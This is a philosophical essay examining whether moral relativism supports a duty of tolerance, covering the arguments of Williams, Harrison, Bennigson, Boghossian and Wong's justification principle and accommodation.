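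Graham makes the same point about Nietzsche, whom he reads as denying that moral views have any objective truth. Nietzsche did not conclude that all moral views deserve equal respect, since one might still be superior because of the strength of will behind it. Graham admits that Nietzsche seems in places to suggest that a supremely confident person could be secure enough to tolerate lesser people. But this tolerance would be a sign of strength, not a duty, and a person could express a strong will just as consistently by suppressing others.

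Some defenders of relativism accept that it has an intolerant form. *How to be a relativist* relies on the distinction between tolerant and intolerant relativism to answer the charges that relativism is descriptively inadequate and self-defeating.

### If facts and values overlap

Harrison's argument assumes that facts about moral systems never entail conclusions about what anyone ought to do. According to Ressler, Harrison admitted that he was being dogmatic about this. Many philosophers doubt that facts and values can be separated so neatly. Calling a man cruel, for example, seems both to describe and to condemn him. Similarly, perhaps a person cannot fully accept as an observer that moral codes are equal without this affecting how she ought to behave as a participant.

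Ressler replies by granting the objection and asking what it would establish. For the sake of argument, he accepts that a person's response to relativism must reflect the structure of what she has recognised, though he is not convinced that anyone can justify this "mirroring requirement". Under the requirement, a person who accepts that rival codes are equal but treats her own as supreme is guilty of a kind of hypocrisy.

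People may welcome the equality of moral codes, dislike it or be indifferent to it. A person who welcomes it will treat all codes as equally good, which seems to lead to tolerance. Another person may be dismayed that her own code has no higher standing than those she despises, and may come to regard them all, including her own, as equally bad. Her apathy or contempt is just as consistent with the equality of codes. She may leave other societies alone because she no longer cares what they do, but if she wanted to interfere, her view would give her no reason not to.

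Someone who takes the equality of moral codes as a plain fact may respond by competing, since equal codes still compete for adherents and resources. Ressler compares this to sport, where a player can respect her opponents, even count them as friends, and still do her best to defeat them once the match begins. Competing on equal terms makes the contest a real one. Such a person might also want to end the competition. If she thinks that a world with one code would be richer or more peaceful, she may try to convert everyone to hers while admitting that another would have served as well. If she hates the rivalry itself, she may try to destroy the competing codes and the people who hold them.

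It is doubtful that all these responses meet the mirroring requirement. A competitor who fights for her own code isn't treating the codes equally, at least while she fights. Ressler can answer that the equality lies in the conditions of the contest, as in sport. But sport also has rules that bind both sides, and a player who cripples her opponents before the match has not competed on equal terms. By that analogy, the requirement might impose some restraint, such as ruling out a war of extermination. It would still permit missionaries, boycotts and propaganda, which a duty of tolerance, as usually understood, would at least partly exclude. Contempt for all codes meets the requirement without this difficulty, and one alternative to tolerance is enough for Ressler's conclusion.

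He concedes that tolerance may follow from some other ways of denying the gap between facts and values, so his reply defeats only one version of the objection. The example of A and B is more secure because it does not assume such a gap. If some principle did derive a universal duty of tolerance from the fact of relativism, the duty would bind the members of B even though their code does not contain it. At least one moral judgment would then be true of them independently of their code, which relativism denies. A relativist who accepts the principle therefore makes an exception to relativism, whatever she thinks about facts and values.

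### Relativism as a normative theory

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli challenges Harrison's argument differently, by denying that relativists are mere observers of morality. In *How Relativism Got Meta*, he argues that relativism is a normative theory, like utilitarianism. Utilitarians think that right and wrong depend on how acts affect well-being, while relativists think that they depend on what some person or society believes. Both theories are accounts of what makes acts right, and Sepielli thinks the relativist's account is a bad one. He argues that the wrongness of an assault depends on what happens between the attacker and the victim, not on the opinions of some third party in another century. He credits the classification of relativism as a normative theory to Ronald Dworkin, who rejected the idea that anyone can judge morality from a standpoint outside it.

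If Sepielli is right, Harrison cannot say that relativists, simply as relativists, have no moral view, because they hold at least that people ought to do what the relevant code requires. What this principle implies about tolerance depends on the code. If the relevant code is the agent's own, members of A ought to leave other societies alone and members of B ought to stop human sacrifice. Utilitarians are in a comparable position, since they favour tolerance where it increases well-being and oppose it where it does not. Relativists, as such, would then have a verdict on each case, and in some cases the verdict would be that people must interfere.

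Sepielli's classification would also complicate the charge of inconsistency. "Everyone ought to follow the code of his own society" applies to everyone, including people whose codes do not include it. A relativist who accepts it already holds one non-relative principle, and she might ask why she should not hold another, about tolerance. She could if the two did not conflict, but they do in the case of B, whose members would have to follow their code and also leave A alone. She would need to say which principle takes priority. If the tolerance principle does, it protects A by overriding the relativist one.

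The classification is controversial. Lew Godwin maintains that relativism describes what moral properties are and does not assign rightness or wrongness to anything. On his view, a relativist who wants to know what to do still needs a standard, which might be utilitarian, contractualist, or simply the norms of the people around her. Godwin's relativist is much like Harrison's observer. Sepielli replies in *More on Relativism* that relativism and utilitarianism each come in two versions. One version says that rightness *depends* on people's attitudes, or on well-being. The other makes the metaphysical claim that the property of being right is *identical* with some fact about attitudes, or about well-being. He allows that the metaphysical version of relativism is metaethical, so Harrison's argument can still apply to it. The example of A and B applies to both versions of relativism.

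Sepielli also speculates about why relativism looks like a view from outside morality. He cites James Beebe and David Sackris, who found that people are least inclined to accept moral objectivism in their late teens and early twenties. Students at that age meet many people who disagree with them, lack the skill to persuade them and want to be liked, so they learn not to say "I'm right and you're wrong". Because everyone takes this rule of conversation for granted, few notice that it is a moral norm, and relativism looks like a neutral statement of it. On this account, some people accept relativism because they already want to be tolerant, so they naturally go on to think it supports tolerance. If so, surveys found relativists to be more tolerant at least partly because tolerant people are drawn to relativism.

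## Can tolerance be rescued as a relative truth?

The simplest way to keep a duty of tolerance after accepting relativism is to make the duty relative too. Suppose the code of a liberal society, L, includes the rule "Everyone ought to leave alone any practice that accords with another society's code." A citizen of L can call the rule true relative to L's code without committing the contradiction Williams found.

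### A duty under one's own code

Although the rule refers to everyone, it binds only the members of L. Richard Lee's course handout *Relativism and Tolerance (Pojman)* quotes the philosopher Louis Pojman's conclusion that the members of a culture without such a principle "have no obligation to be tolerant". The societies most likely to interfere with others presumably lack this principle, so the duty doesn't apply where it would be most useful.

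If the citizen of L is an appraiser relativist, she can at least blame outsiders who break the rule. She can truly say that a missionary from B, an intolerant society, did wrong when he broke up a foreign ritual, but he can just as truly reply that he did right.

Paul Boghossian argues in *Three Kinds of Relativism* that people who think moral truth is relative have no comfortable answer when asked whether someone who disagrees with them is mistaken. In his example, Dora believes that health care ought to be universal and Norma denies it, and each belief is true relative to the standards of the woman who holds it. Given her belief, Dora must accept that it is true, that Norma's denial is false, and so that Norma has made a mistake. But Norma reasoned impeccably from her standards, so the mistake must lie in the standards. Dora then seems to regard her own standards as the correct ones, just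 as an objectivist would.

Dora could say instead that a belief is correct whenever it is true from the believer's own perspective. Norma would then have made no mistake, but it would no longer be clear what the two women disagree about. Boghossian compares them to one person who says "It is morning" in the morning and another who says "It is afternoon" in the afternoon.

If the citizen of L thinks the missionary is mistaken, she is no less critical of B than an objectivist would be, despite her relativism. If she thinks he is not mistaken, she has no grounds to object to his intolerance. She can probably accept the first option, since she can add that "B's standards are mistaken" is true only relative to L's code. Her criticism is then sincere, but it gives the missionary no reason to stop being intolerant.

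Other relativists include the code in the judgment, so that the citizen of L says only that interference is wrong *according to L's code*. Boghossian objects in *Relativism about Morality* that this is no longer a moral judgment. Everyone can agree that educating girls is right according to one code and wrong according to the code of the Taliban, whatever they think about educating girls. In the same way, the missionary can agree that L's code forbids interference and then interfere. The statement alone would not restrain a citizen of L either, since she holds back because she accepts the code.

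If a duty of tolerance is true only relative to a society's moral code, it binds that society's members for as long as the code contains it, and it protects whichever foreigners the code covers. The duty rests on the members' acceptance of it. Relativism adds nothing to this, since an objectivist could live in that society and follow the same rule.

### Bennigson's argument from agent relativism

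Bennigson gives relativism a larger role in the case for tolerance. According to Ressler, Bennigson replies to Williams that the vulgar relativist does not need a non-relative sense of "right", because tolerance can follow from agent relativism together with principles that people already plausibly hold about when they may interfere with one another. A 2021 essay in the New Statesman says a liberal morality can include one such principle, that whenever someone is permitted to make a choice, others are forbidden to interfere with it. The choice may be as trivial as wearing a mullet or as serious as declining to give up one's life to save two strangers.

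Suppose that F, the society that forbids polygamy, has a principle like this in its code. The argument can then run as follows:

1. Whether an act is wrong depends on the code of the person who does it.
2. P's code permits a man in P to marry a second wife.
3. So he does no wrong in marrying her.
4. F's code forbids its members to interfere with people who do no wrong.
5. So a citizen of F does wrong if she interferes with the marriage.

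Step 4 has to bring in the interferer's own code, because step 1 applies to her interference as well as to his marriage. "Wrong" in the conclusion therefore means wrong by F's code, and Williams's charge of contradiction does not apply. For the same reason, the conclusion isn't universal, since it does not cover societies whose codes have no rule like the one in step 4.

Class notes from Pomona College discuss a shorter argument that because each society's code is correct for its own members, they should not use it as a basis for interfering with another society. The lecturer admits that the connection between relativism and tolerance is surprisingly hard to make. The shorter argument has nothing like step 4, so even if F's ban on polygamy does not apply to the man in P, another part of F's code may still require the woman in F to stop him.

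Step 3 is the strong claim that if the relevant society's code permits an act, the person may do it "full stop", and anyone who says otherwise is mistaken, as Shelly Kagan explains in *Answering Moral Skepticism*. Appraiser relativism, the more common form among philosophers, does not allow this step, so most of the people the argument might have helped cannot use it.

### Whether relativism does the work

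Ressler wonders whether the tolerance comes from relativism or from the added principle. He suggests that relativism is not mainly responsible for the tolerance if the principle would produce the same tolerance when combined with mere disagreement about what is right. Bennigson recognises this problem in an argument by David Wong, who adds a principle derived from Kant, but Ressler is not sure that Bennigson's own argument avoids it.

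The five steps above avoid this problem. If we replace step 1 with the statement that P and F disagree about polygamy, nothing follows about whether the man does wrong. An objectivist in F will say that he does, and that the rule in step 4 therefore doesn't protect him. But the problem would return if the rule instead forbade interfering with people who *sincerely believe* that they do no wrong. The man's beliefs would then be enough to protect him, whether or not relativism was true.

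Relativism changes whom the original rule covers. In LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, David Velleman compares "wrong" to "tall", since someone who is tall for an Mbuti may not be tall for a Kikuyu. A rule about "people who do no wrong" is incomplete in the same way until someone specifies the community. The citizens of F presumably adopted their rule with F's own standards in mind. If they become agent relativists, the rule also covers everyone in the world who does no wrong by their own society's code. The citizens may well not want to keep a rule that broad.

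Suppose the second wife does not want to marry, but P's code allows her father to give her away regardless. Neither the father nor the husband does wrong by that code. If the rule in step 4 has no exceptions, a visitor from F who helps the girl escape does wrong. Few people who believe in leaving the innocent alone would accept that. The girl cannot even truly say that the two men wrong her, since whether they do depends on P's code too.

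The results are stranger when the victims belong to another society. The Crimean Tatars thought it permissible to enslave Russians, so under agent relativism their slave raids were not wrong. The rule, though intended to protect societies from interference, would forbid a third society to stop the raids. It would also forbid the Russians to resist if their own code contained it.

People can avoid these results by adopting a rule based on what an act does to its victims. Tilley describes a rule on which we should interfere only if three conditions hold: the act seriously violates someone's autonomy or causes significant injury, it is not done to defend an innocent person, and our interference is likely to remedy the harm. Whether or not relativism is true, this rule would allow the visitor to help the girl if the help was likely to work, but would forbid her from breaking up a marriage between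 willing and uninjured adults, even if she thought the marriage wrong.

F's code could also combine the two kinds of rule by forbidding interference with people who do no wrong, unless they injure an unwilling person. Agent relativism would then protect some practices that the citizens of F might otherwise feel free to stop, such as polygamy among willing adults or eating an animal that F holds sacred. This strengthens the argument, but much less than the vulgar relativist hoped.

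Even there, the argument does not quite secure tolerance, because tolerance involves restraining a moral objection, and a person who accepts step 3 no longer has one. She may also be unwilling to give up her objection. *The Way Things Go* defends relativism against the accusation that "anything goes" by arguing that relativism is about what happens when we call something right or wrong, not about what goes. An agent relativist who relies on step 3 can't use this defence, because according to step 3, what goes in P is whatever P's code permits.

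Bennigson's argument, then, gives a duty of non-interference to agent relativists whose own code contains a suitable rule. They owe this duty to foreigners who act within their own codes. If the rule has an exception for victims, they owe it only to those foreigners who also don't injure anyone against that person's will.

### Tolerance as the one non-relative truth

A relativist who wants a duty that binds B as well as L must accept at least one non-relative moral truth. Boghossian uses the deliberately oxymoronic name "absolutist relativism" for views that derive their relativism from a few non-relative principles, and he takes etiquette as his model. In Tokyo, people slurp their noodles to show appreciation, while elsewhere parents tell their children to stop. A parent who says "It is rude to slurp noodles in our community" means to give the child a reason to stop, even though the sentence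 looks like a remark about local habits that someone from Tokyo could accept.

He explains this by a further norm that we all accept, namely that in certain matters people ought to behave as the community they are in considers appropriate. This norm applies to everyone and is not relative to any community, but the behaviour it requires varies from place to place.

A moral relativist could adopt a similar principle for "a certain range of morally sensitive questions". Boghossian finds nothing incoherent in making duties depend on circumstances. A driver's duty to stop for a stranded motorist, for example, depends on whether other people are around to help and whether the driver has an emergency of his own. The circumstances can also include people's moral codes. But like the consequentialist's verdicts on polygamy, these duties hold for everyone in the same circumstances, so the view implies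 that there are universal moral facts.

"Follow the local code" falls short of a duty of tolerance, however. It governs how travellers behave abroad but leaves people at home free to treat foreigners in whatever way their own code allows. It can also require more of travellers than tolerance does. In *Interlude*, Williams distinguishes doing as the Romans do from putting up with what they do. A visitor can put up with a sacrifice by staying away, but the rule would make him attend if the local code required it.

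A relativist would do better to make tolerance the one exception to relativism. On this view, everyone ought to leave alone any practice that accords with another society's code, and all other moral truths are relative. To show that the exception is not ad hoc, the relativist must explain why the arguments that are supposed to make all other moral truths relative don't apply to tolerance.

It is hard to justify treating tolerance as an exception to relativism. Boghossian points out that relativists have two strong arguments against non-relative moral facts: it is difficult to see where such facts could come from or how anyone could know them. Someone who claims to know one of these facts can no longer use either argument. The argument from disagreement does not justify an exception either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most arguments for relativism start from moral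 disagreements that reason seems unable to resolve, and people disagree about tolerance as stubbornly as they do about polygamy.

The relativist might answer that tolerance is special because it governs relations between codes. P and F can each regulate marriage by their own standards, but when they clash, neither code can settle the dispute without assuming its own authority. They therefore need a rule with authority over both. This is probably the best defence of the exception. Still, two societies may need a common rule even if no such rule is true, and they could choose one other than tolerance, such as letting the larger society's code prevail or drawing lots.

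A different defence starts from what moral codes are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Copp holds that a code is justified for a society only if the society would be rationally required to select it. That depends partly on the society's values, which vary, and more on basic needs that Copp thinks all societies share, such as maintaining their population and their system of cooperation. A relativist might argue that no society can meet these needs unless others leave it alone. Making an exception for tolerance on this basis would not be ad hoc. But Copp also thinks that every justified code will promote people's physical survival, self-respect and friendships. Tolerance would then be one of several universal requirements, and the others would limit it, because a code that lets a father give his daughter away against her will does little to promote her self-respect.

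Boghossian reaches a similar conclusion without Copp's theory. He thinks that once we admit some non-relative moral principles, it is hard not to admit as many as there intuitively seem to be. It is plausible that we should adjust our table manners to local practice, but not our views on how to treat children or the sick. This does not prove that there are several non-relative moral truths, since a person can consistently believe in exactly one. But anyone who accepts only tolerance has to explain why, when the wrongness of torturing children seems at least as certain.

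She also has to accept that the girl in P has no non-relative right to refuse the marriage, while everyone has a non-relative duty to leave the girl's father alone. An objectivist who believes in tolerance can weigh it against a duty to rescue people, but if tolerance is the only non-relative moral truth, no other duty of the same standing can outweigh it. The relativist could add an exception for unwilling victims, but the exception would also have to be non-relative, and she would then be making a non-relative judgment about how people may treat one another within a society.

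A non-relative duty of tolerance binds everyone and protects every society, as the vulgar relativist wanted. But a relativist who appeals to this duty is assuming it. Relativism about the rest of morality does not support the duty, and only removes the other non-relative duties that might have limited it.

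## Does adding a moral principle repair the inference?

Relativism may support tolerance when combined with a moral principle. People who argue from relativism to tolerance usually hold some moral views already, and one of these may supply the missing premise. David Wong, an American philosopher who defends relativism, developed this idea furthest, in chapter 12 of *Moral Relativity* (1984).

Wong agrees with Williams and Harrison that relativism alone doesn't entail a duty of tolerance. But he thinks they overlooked an unstated ethical premise in the reasoning of the anthropologists and others they criticised. 鍾 (2021), in *Rethinking the Relation Between Moral Relativism and Tolerance*, a master's thesis written in Chinese, explains Wong's reply by comparing relativism to a map. A map doesn't determine where a traveller should go, but once she has chosen a destination, it affects which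 road she should take.

### The justification principle

Wong derives his premise, the *justification principle*, from Kant's idea that persons are ends in themselves. Under this principle, we should not interfere with other people's ends unless we could justify the interference to them in terms they would accept if they were fully rational and knew all the relevant circumstances. Interfering without such a justification denies them what Wong calls "the respect due rational beings".

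The conditions about rationality and information prevent people from vetoing an interference out of ignorance. A man about to drink from a poisoned well may resent the stranger who knocks the cup from his hand, but he would accept it if he knew about the poison. The stranger's reasons must also be ones that the man could accept, so being sure that she is right is not enough.

Suppose the code of L, a liberal society, contains the principle. Wong's argument then runs roughly as follows:

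1. The citizens of L ought not to interfere with people unless they could justify the interference to those people, if they were rational and well informed.
2. If relativism is true, rational and well-informed people can have different moral codes, and no code has authority over all of them.
3. So L's citizens could not justify some interferences to the people affected, even though L's own code otherwise supports them.
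4. So L's citizens ought to refrain from those interferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with freedom of the press. L recognises an individual right to free speech, while another society restricts its press for the good of the community. Suppose L is considering a trade embargo to make the other government lift its restrictions. L's citizens can appeal to the right to free speech, which has authority for them but not for the officials they want to persuade. Logic and facts alone would not give the officials a reason to accept the embargo, so L ought not to impose it.

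The officials may be reasonable people. Wong, in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), says a case can be made for restricting speech that seriously threatens the understandings on which mutual trust depends. He mentions the laws against Holocaust denial in many European countries. A society could share L's concern for free speech and still give more weight to trust.

### What relativism adds to the principle

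The justification principle is already a principle of tolerance, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to leave other people alone even if she isn't a relativist. Relativism is supposed to make the principle forbid interference in more cases. We can see how by separating three situations the officials might be in.

| The officials' situation | Could L justify the embargo to them if objectivism is true? | Could L do so if relativism is true? |
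|---|---|---|
| They restrict the press because they wrongly believe that free newspapers would cause riots | Perhaps, by correcting the mistake | Perhaps, in the same way |
| Their own code forbids censorship that shields corrupt officials, and theirs does | Perhaps, by appealing to their code | Perhaps, in the same way |
| They know the facts and apply their own code correctly | Perhaps, by showing that everyone has a right to free speech | No |

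L supports at most a "perhaps" in any of these cases, because an official could admit that censorship is wrong and still object to a foreign embargo.

Relativism makes a difference only in the last row. An objectivist who believes that any reasonable and well-informed person can come to know moral truths must think the officials have missed some evidence or made a mistake in reasoning. L could then justify itself by showing them what they missed, but if relativism is true, they may have missed nothing.

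In the other rows, L does not need a non-relative moral truth. 鍾 gives the example of a racist who agrees that people should respect one another but applies this only to his own race. A critic can justify interfering with him by showing no clear difference between his own people and outsiders. Relativism therefore does not protect every practice a society has. Under Wong's principle, it gives extra protection only to people who would still defend what they do by their own code after correcting their mistakes.

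It is also unclear whom L would have to persuade. The embargo would obstruct the officials' aims, but the journalists they have silenced, who belong to the same society, might welcome it. If L must justify itself only to those whose ends it obstructs, the journalists' agreement doesn't help. The officials do not have to justify the censorship to the journalists unless their own code contains the principle. So the principle could protect a government from outsiders without protecting its subjects from that government, even though the argument begins with respect for persons.

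### How much the duty weighs

Harrison objected that people who followed the justification principle could hardly act at all, since almost every important action has opponents. The principle also seems to undermine itself. If L drops the embargo because the officials would not accept it, the officials have arguably interfered with L's ends, and L could demand a justification from them.

As 鍾 explains, Wong answers that the principle creates only a *prima facie* duty, which other duties can outweigh. In his example, people who find same-sex marriage distasteful may not ban it merely for that reason, but a couple need not give up marrying because their neighbours would be upset.

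This answer prevents the paralysis, but it also makes the resulting tolerance less secure. A citizen of L could admit that she cannot justify the embargo to the officials and still support it because she thinks the journalists' rights matter more. Wong offers no general procedure for deciding which duty prevails, though he suggests that people can sometimes compromise. How much tolerance L owes the officials therefore depends on the rest of L's code, and relativism does not affect how much weight each duty has in that code.

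Wong applied his argument to abortion, where the weighing is especially difficult. Ressler lists Philip Devine's article "Relativism, Abortion, and Tolerance" (1987) as a criticism of Wong's views. Abortion is a difficult case for the justification principle because the two sides disagree about which act is the interference. A woman who wants an abortion regards a ban as interference with her life. An opponent who believes that the foetus is a person regards the abortion as interference with the foetus, which cannot accept or reject a justification. If the principle requires only the woman's agreement, the opponent will say that it leaves out the victim. Even if he accepts a prima facie duty to leave her alone, he can say that the duty to protect a life outweighs it.

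Harrison also argued that anyone who refrains from interfering because it is unacceptable under another society's code must regard that code as more reasonable than her own. Wong replied that such a person is only weighing two principles within her own code. 鍾 is not persuaded, because under the justification principle that person must consult the other society's code to find out what she may do.

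Wong seems to be right about this. A host with no dietary rules of his own may leave pork off the menu because a guest's religion forbids it. He consults her religion to learn what she can eat, but he does so because of his own standard of hospitality, and he need not think her religion more reasonable than his own views. Likewise, L can treat the officials' values as facts about what they would accept without giving them authority over L.

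鍾's related point about motivation is harder to answer. Most people will probably interfere when they find that their own morality supports doing so and only the other side's values oppose it. This would not make Wong's argument invalid, but it would limit how much tolerance the argument produces in practice.

### Borrowing from Kant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a relativist would still have a reason to accept a principle derived from Kant, who rejected relativism. Kant thought that the duty to respect persons binds all rational beings simply because they are rational. A relativist cannot say this of any moral duty, so she cannot use Kant's reason for accepting the principle.

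Wong thinks that the justification principle has other support. According to 鍾, Wong argues that a utilitarian like John Stuart Mill could accept it, because Mill thought that people need autonomy to live well and that the state reduces general welfare when it interferes for any purpose except preventing harm. Wong also thinks that the right to freedom defended by the philosopher Alan Gewirth could serve the same purpose. Under this right, other people may involve us in their dealings only with our informed and unforced consent. Someone might also accept the justification principle out of sympathy, or because she wants to live in a community whose members respect one another.

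These replies show that a relativist can hold the principle consistently. Her moral code may contain it regardless of who first proposed it or what that person believed about metaethics. But Mill and Gewirth, like Kant, were not relativists, and their arguments will appeal mostly to people who already care a great deal about individual freedom. A society that puts harmony or obedience first might understand all of these arguments and still not be persuaded.

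Wong's argument does not apply to such a society. Like a duty of tolerance that is true only relative to L's code, the justification principle gives a reason for tolerance only to people who accept it. In a 1989 review essay on Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Wong conceded that relativists cannot coherently claim that everyone has a reason to be tolerant, though he maintained that people with liberal or contractualist moralities do have one.

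He also distinguishes the people to whom a principle applies from those to whom it can be justified. In his view, the justification principle can be true of everyone, given the standards that fix its truth conditions, even if some people have no reason to follow it. So the missionary from B who broke up a foreign ritual could agree that he had violated the principle and still ask why he should care.

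The principle even makes it harder for L to protect other societies from B. Suppose B is about to invade A to end human sacrifice there. L could stop the invasion only by interfering with B's ends, and it could not justify this to the people of B if they are rational, well informed and committed to a code that requires them to invade. So the principle gives L a reason to stand aside while B imposes its morality on A. L may decide that other considerations outweigh this reason, but they would have to come from other parts of its code.

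### Taking relativism out of the argument

Bennigson, whose own repair relies on agent relativism, thinks that relativism plays no real part in Wong's argument. In a passage Ressler quotes, he claims that only some types of relativism provide "particular grounds for tolerance" and that Wong's is not among them. He takes Wong to be an appraiser relativist. Agent relativism at least implies that the officials do no wrong if their code permits censorship, whereas an appraiser relativist in L can say that they do. Wong's principle protects them only because L could not bring them to agree, and something other than relativism could explain that.

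We can check this with Ressler's test, which replaces relativism with mere disagreement to see whether the duty of tolerance still follows. The result depends on the kind of disagreement. If we know only that the officials disagree with L about the press, we can't yet infer that the embargo is wrong, because they might be misinformed, and the justification principle concerns what they would accept if they were not. But if the officials would still reject L's case after learning all the facts and reasoning perfectly, the principle counts against the embargo whether or not moral truth is relative. It would do so even if there were a non-relative right to free speech that L couldn't prove to them.

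Some people who are not relativists believe in disagreements of this kind. Isaiah Berlin, a British philosopher who called himself a pluralist and rejected the label "relativist", held that objective values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure. If the values of a free press and a close community are also like this, L may have no argument that would persuade an official who has chosen community. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing even in free and sincere discussion. His reasons include that the evidence is complicated, moral concepts are vague, and people's different experiences affect how they weigh the same considerations. Rawls's explanation doesn't depend on any theory of what morality is. A follower of Berlin or Rawls could add the justification principle and reach Wong's conclusion about the press.

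If we instead keep relativism and remove the principle, the argument fails. L's citizens would know that the officials could never accept the embargo, but they would have no reason to count this against the embargo.

Wong's conclusion follows from the principle and the disagreement that would remain among fully rational and well-informed people. It does not depend on relativism, even if relativism is the best explanation of that disagreement, as a defender of Wong might say. People may associate relativism with tolerance partly because the two can be supported by the same belief, that reason cannot settle a moral dispute. This belief is a common reason for accepting relativism, and for people who think they owe others a justification, it is also a reason for tolerance.

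Relativism can still change what a particular person ought to conclude. Someone who accepts the justification principle and believes that reason can settle every moral question may think that L could justify the embargo. If she becomes a relativist, she has to give up that belief, and so gains a reason for tolerance. She would gain the same reason by becoming a pluralist like Berlin.

### Accommodation

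In *Natural Moralities* (2006) and *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong gives a different argument, which does not depend on whether a society accepts the justification principle. He now defines relativism as the view that there is no single true or most justified morality. His own version, *pluralistic relativism*, is the view that more than one morality, but not every morality, is true or most justified.

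Wong introduces the idea through his childhood as a Chinese American in the Midwest. His mother could not understand the American obsession with happiness, because she thought a person should first fulfil her responsibilities to others, above all to her family. He half agreed with her and half wanted to be free to pursue happiness. He thinks many moral conflicts are like this one. Both sides recognise the values of relationship and personal autonomy but rank them differently, and each ranking may belong to a true morality.

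Other moralities fail because they do not meet certain universal constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong thinks the function of morality is to promote both social cooperation and individual flourishing. Since people are fairly self-interested, a morality cannot sustain cooperation without some norm of reciprocity, under which people return good for good. People also need close relationships, such as family ties, to become effective agents with a secure identity, so an adequate morality must leave room for personal attachments. These constraints come from human nature and the conditions of human life, so a society cannot escape them by adopting a code that ignores them.

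Wong argues that every adequate morality will also include the value of *accommodation*, a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relations with people we seriously disagree with. Besides non-interference, accommodation involves trying to learn from those people, compromising with them and preserving our relationships with them.

Wong describes a scene from the film *A Great Wall* (1986) that can illustrate the difference. A girl in China learns about privacy from her Chinese American cousin and objects when her mother opens her letters. Her mother can't understand why she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life. If the mother stopped opening the letters but still thought the objection absurd, she would be tolerating it. To accommodate her daughter, she would also try to understand why privacy mattered to her, and the daughter would try to understand why her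 mother experienced it as a loss of closeness. They might agree that the mother will leave the letters sealed and the girl will talk more about her friends.

Wong also gives reasons for wanting to learn from people who disagree with us. Other people have held very different intuitions that were as unshakable as ours. Euclid's axioms once seemed to be certain truths about physical space, yet mathematicians now regard them as hypotheses with alternatives. Wong thinks such reflections call for further inquiry into other moral traditions, and that losing confidence in our moral beliefs may rightly affect how we act on them. An objectivist who thinks there is one true morality, but is unsure whether she has found it, could accept all of this.

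The argument for accommodation can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Any adequate morality must promote social cooperation.
2. Serious moral disagreement is inevitable among people who need to cooperate.
3. A morality that gave its followers no reason to keep the peace with those who disagreed would undermine cooperation.
4. So any adequate morality includes the value of accommodation.

Wong's relativism helps explain step 2, because if several moralities are true, even people who make no mistakes may disagree. But step 2 could be true even if there were only one true morality, since people would still be biased or badly informed about it. An objectivist can therefore accept the whole argument. Without step 1, however, a society that cares nothing for cooperation has no reason to be accommodating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that Wong's argument relies on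 the non-relativist part of his theory and is not strictly an argument from relativism to accommodation.

Because the value comes from the universal constraints, Wong can criticise B in a way he could not in 1984. If B's code has no place for accommodation, it is inadequate, whatever the people of B believe. Wong does not contradict himself as the vulgar relativist did, because he never claims that all moral truth is relative to what a society accepts. Accommodation is also not an arbitrary exception to his relativism, since he derives it from the same account of morality's function that supports the other constraints.

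It is less clear that B has to accommodate foreigners. Cooperation within B might flourish under a code that teaches its members to settle their own quarrels peacefully and to unite against outsiders. For step 3 to protect A, the cooperation that morality promotes must extend across societies. That is plausible where societies trade, share a river or have to live with each other's migrants, but less so where they hardly meet.

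Even if every true morality includes accommodation, accommodation is only one value among several, and Wong allows that true moralities can rank their shared values differently. One might rank saving the victims of human sacrifice above keeping the peace with the people who sacrifice them. Its followers would have a reason to try persuasion and compromise first, but if these failed, they could interfere without abandoning accommodation as a value.

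## Did Williams accept any relativist limit on judging others?

Williams defended a limited relativism after rejecting the vulgar kind. He first set it out in "The Truth in Relativism" (1974–75) and developed it in chapter 9 of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where he called it the *relativism of distance*. It restricts moral judgment of societies so remote that nobody today could live as their members did. It has almost no bearing on how to treat people alive now.

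### Real and notional confrontations

Williams begins the chapter by rejecting the idea that "right" contains a hidden reference to a society. He imagines a very traditional society meeting another culture for the first time. Its members had never thought of living differently and had no idea of "us" as opposed to other people, so their word for "right" could hardly have meant "right for us". Now they have to respond to practices that their rules were not made to address. If they limit the rules to themselves, they are making a new decision, not discovering something about their language.

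Williams also repeats his earlier point that people's moral reactions extend to practices in other cultures, and adds that these reactions need not rest on a misunderstanding. People who know that the priests see a human sacrifice as a ritual can still be horrified by it as the deliberate killing of a captive.

But suppose someone understands how moral outlooks vary and thinks that no argument could show which is right. Williams considers it a "remarkably inadequate response" for her simply to go on saying that her own society is right and all the others are wrong. He calls it "seriously confused" to conclude instead that she must be equally well disposed to every outlook, because that turns relativism into a non-relative morality of universal toleration. He had made the same charge in 1972, but by 1985 he also wanted to find a better response to moral variety.

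Williams's proposal depends on whether people could actually adopt the outlook they are judging. An outlook is a real option for a group if they already hold it, or if they could adopt it in their actual historical circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves extensively. Two outlooks are in *real confrontation* when both are real options for some group. In a *notional confrontation*, people know about both outlooks, but at least one is not a real option for them.

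The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now. An enthusiast can learn to use the sword, but he has no feudal lord to serve and no society that would treat him as a samurai. Williams thinks that even a group of enthusiasts could not reproduce that life. Modern people also cannot take up the life of surviving traditional societies, however much they might like to, although members of those societies can take up some version of modern technological life.

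According to the relativism of distance, it is appropriate to apply words such as "right" and "wrong" to an outlook only in a real confrontation, not a notional one. Williams applies this restriction to "fairly large-scale systems" of belief and attitude, not to single acts, so we may still call a particular samurai brave or cruel. But he warns that when we do, we often take the man out of the practices he lived in, and so fail to see him realistically.

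In science, by contrast, no chemist could now return to the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but chemists can still say that the theory is false. In "Human Rights and Relativism", an essay in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams suggests that morality differs because scientists can explain why earlier people were mistaken about combustion, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why Louis XIV failed to see that liberalism was correct. The exceptions are perhaps followers of Hegel or Marx, who think that morality progresses through history.

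### Why nobody gains protection from it

Williams writes that relativism about places that are merely far away is "of no interest or application in the modern world". All confrontations between present-day cultures are real, so people may still call each other's practices right or wrong. The relativist limit applies mainly to the past, which nobody can invade or impose sanctions on. If the past were just another country, he remarks in the 2005 essay, "we might have to wonder what to do about it". Moral judgment therefore still applies wherever one living society could interfere with another, and those are the cases where a universal duty of tolerance would be needed.

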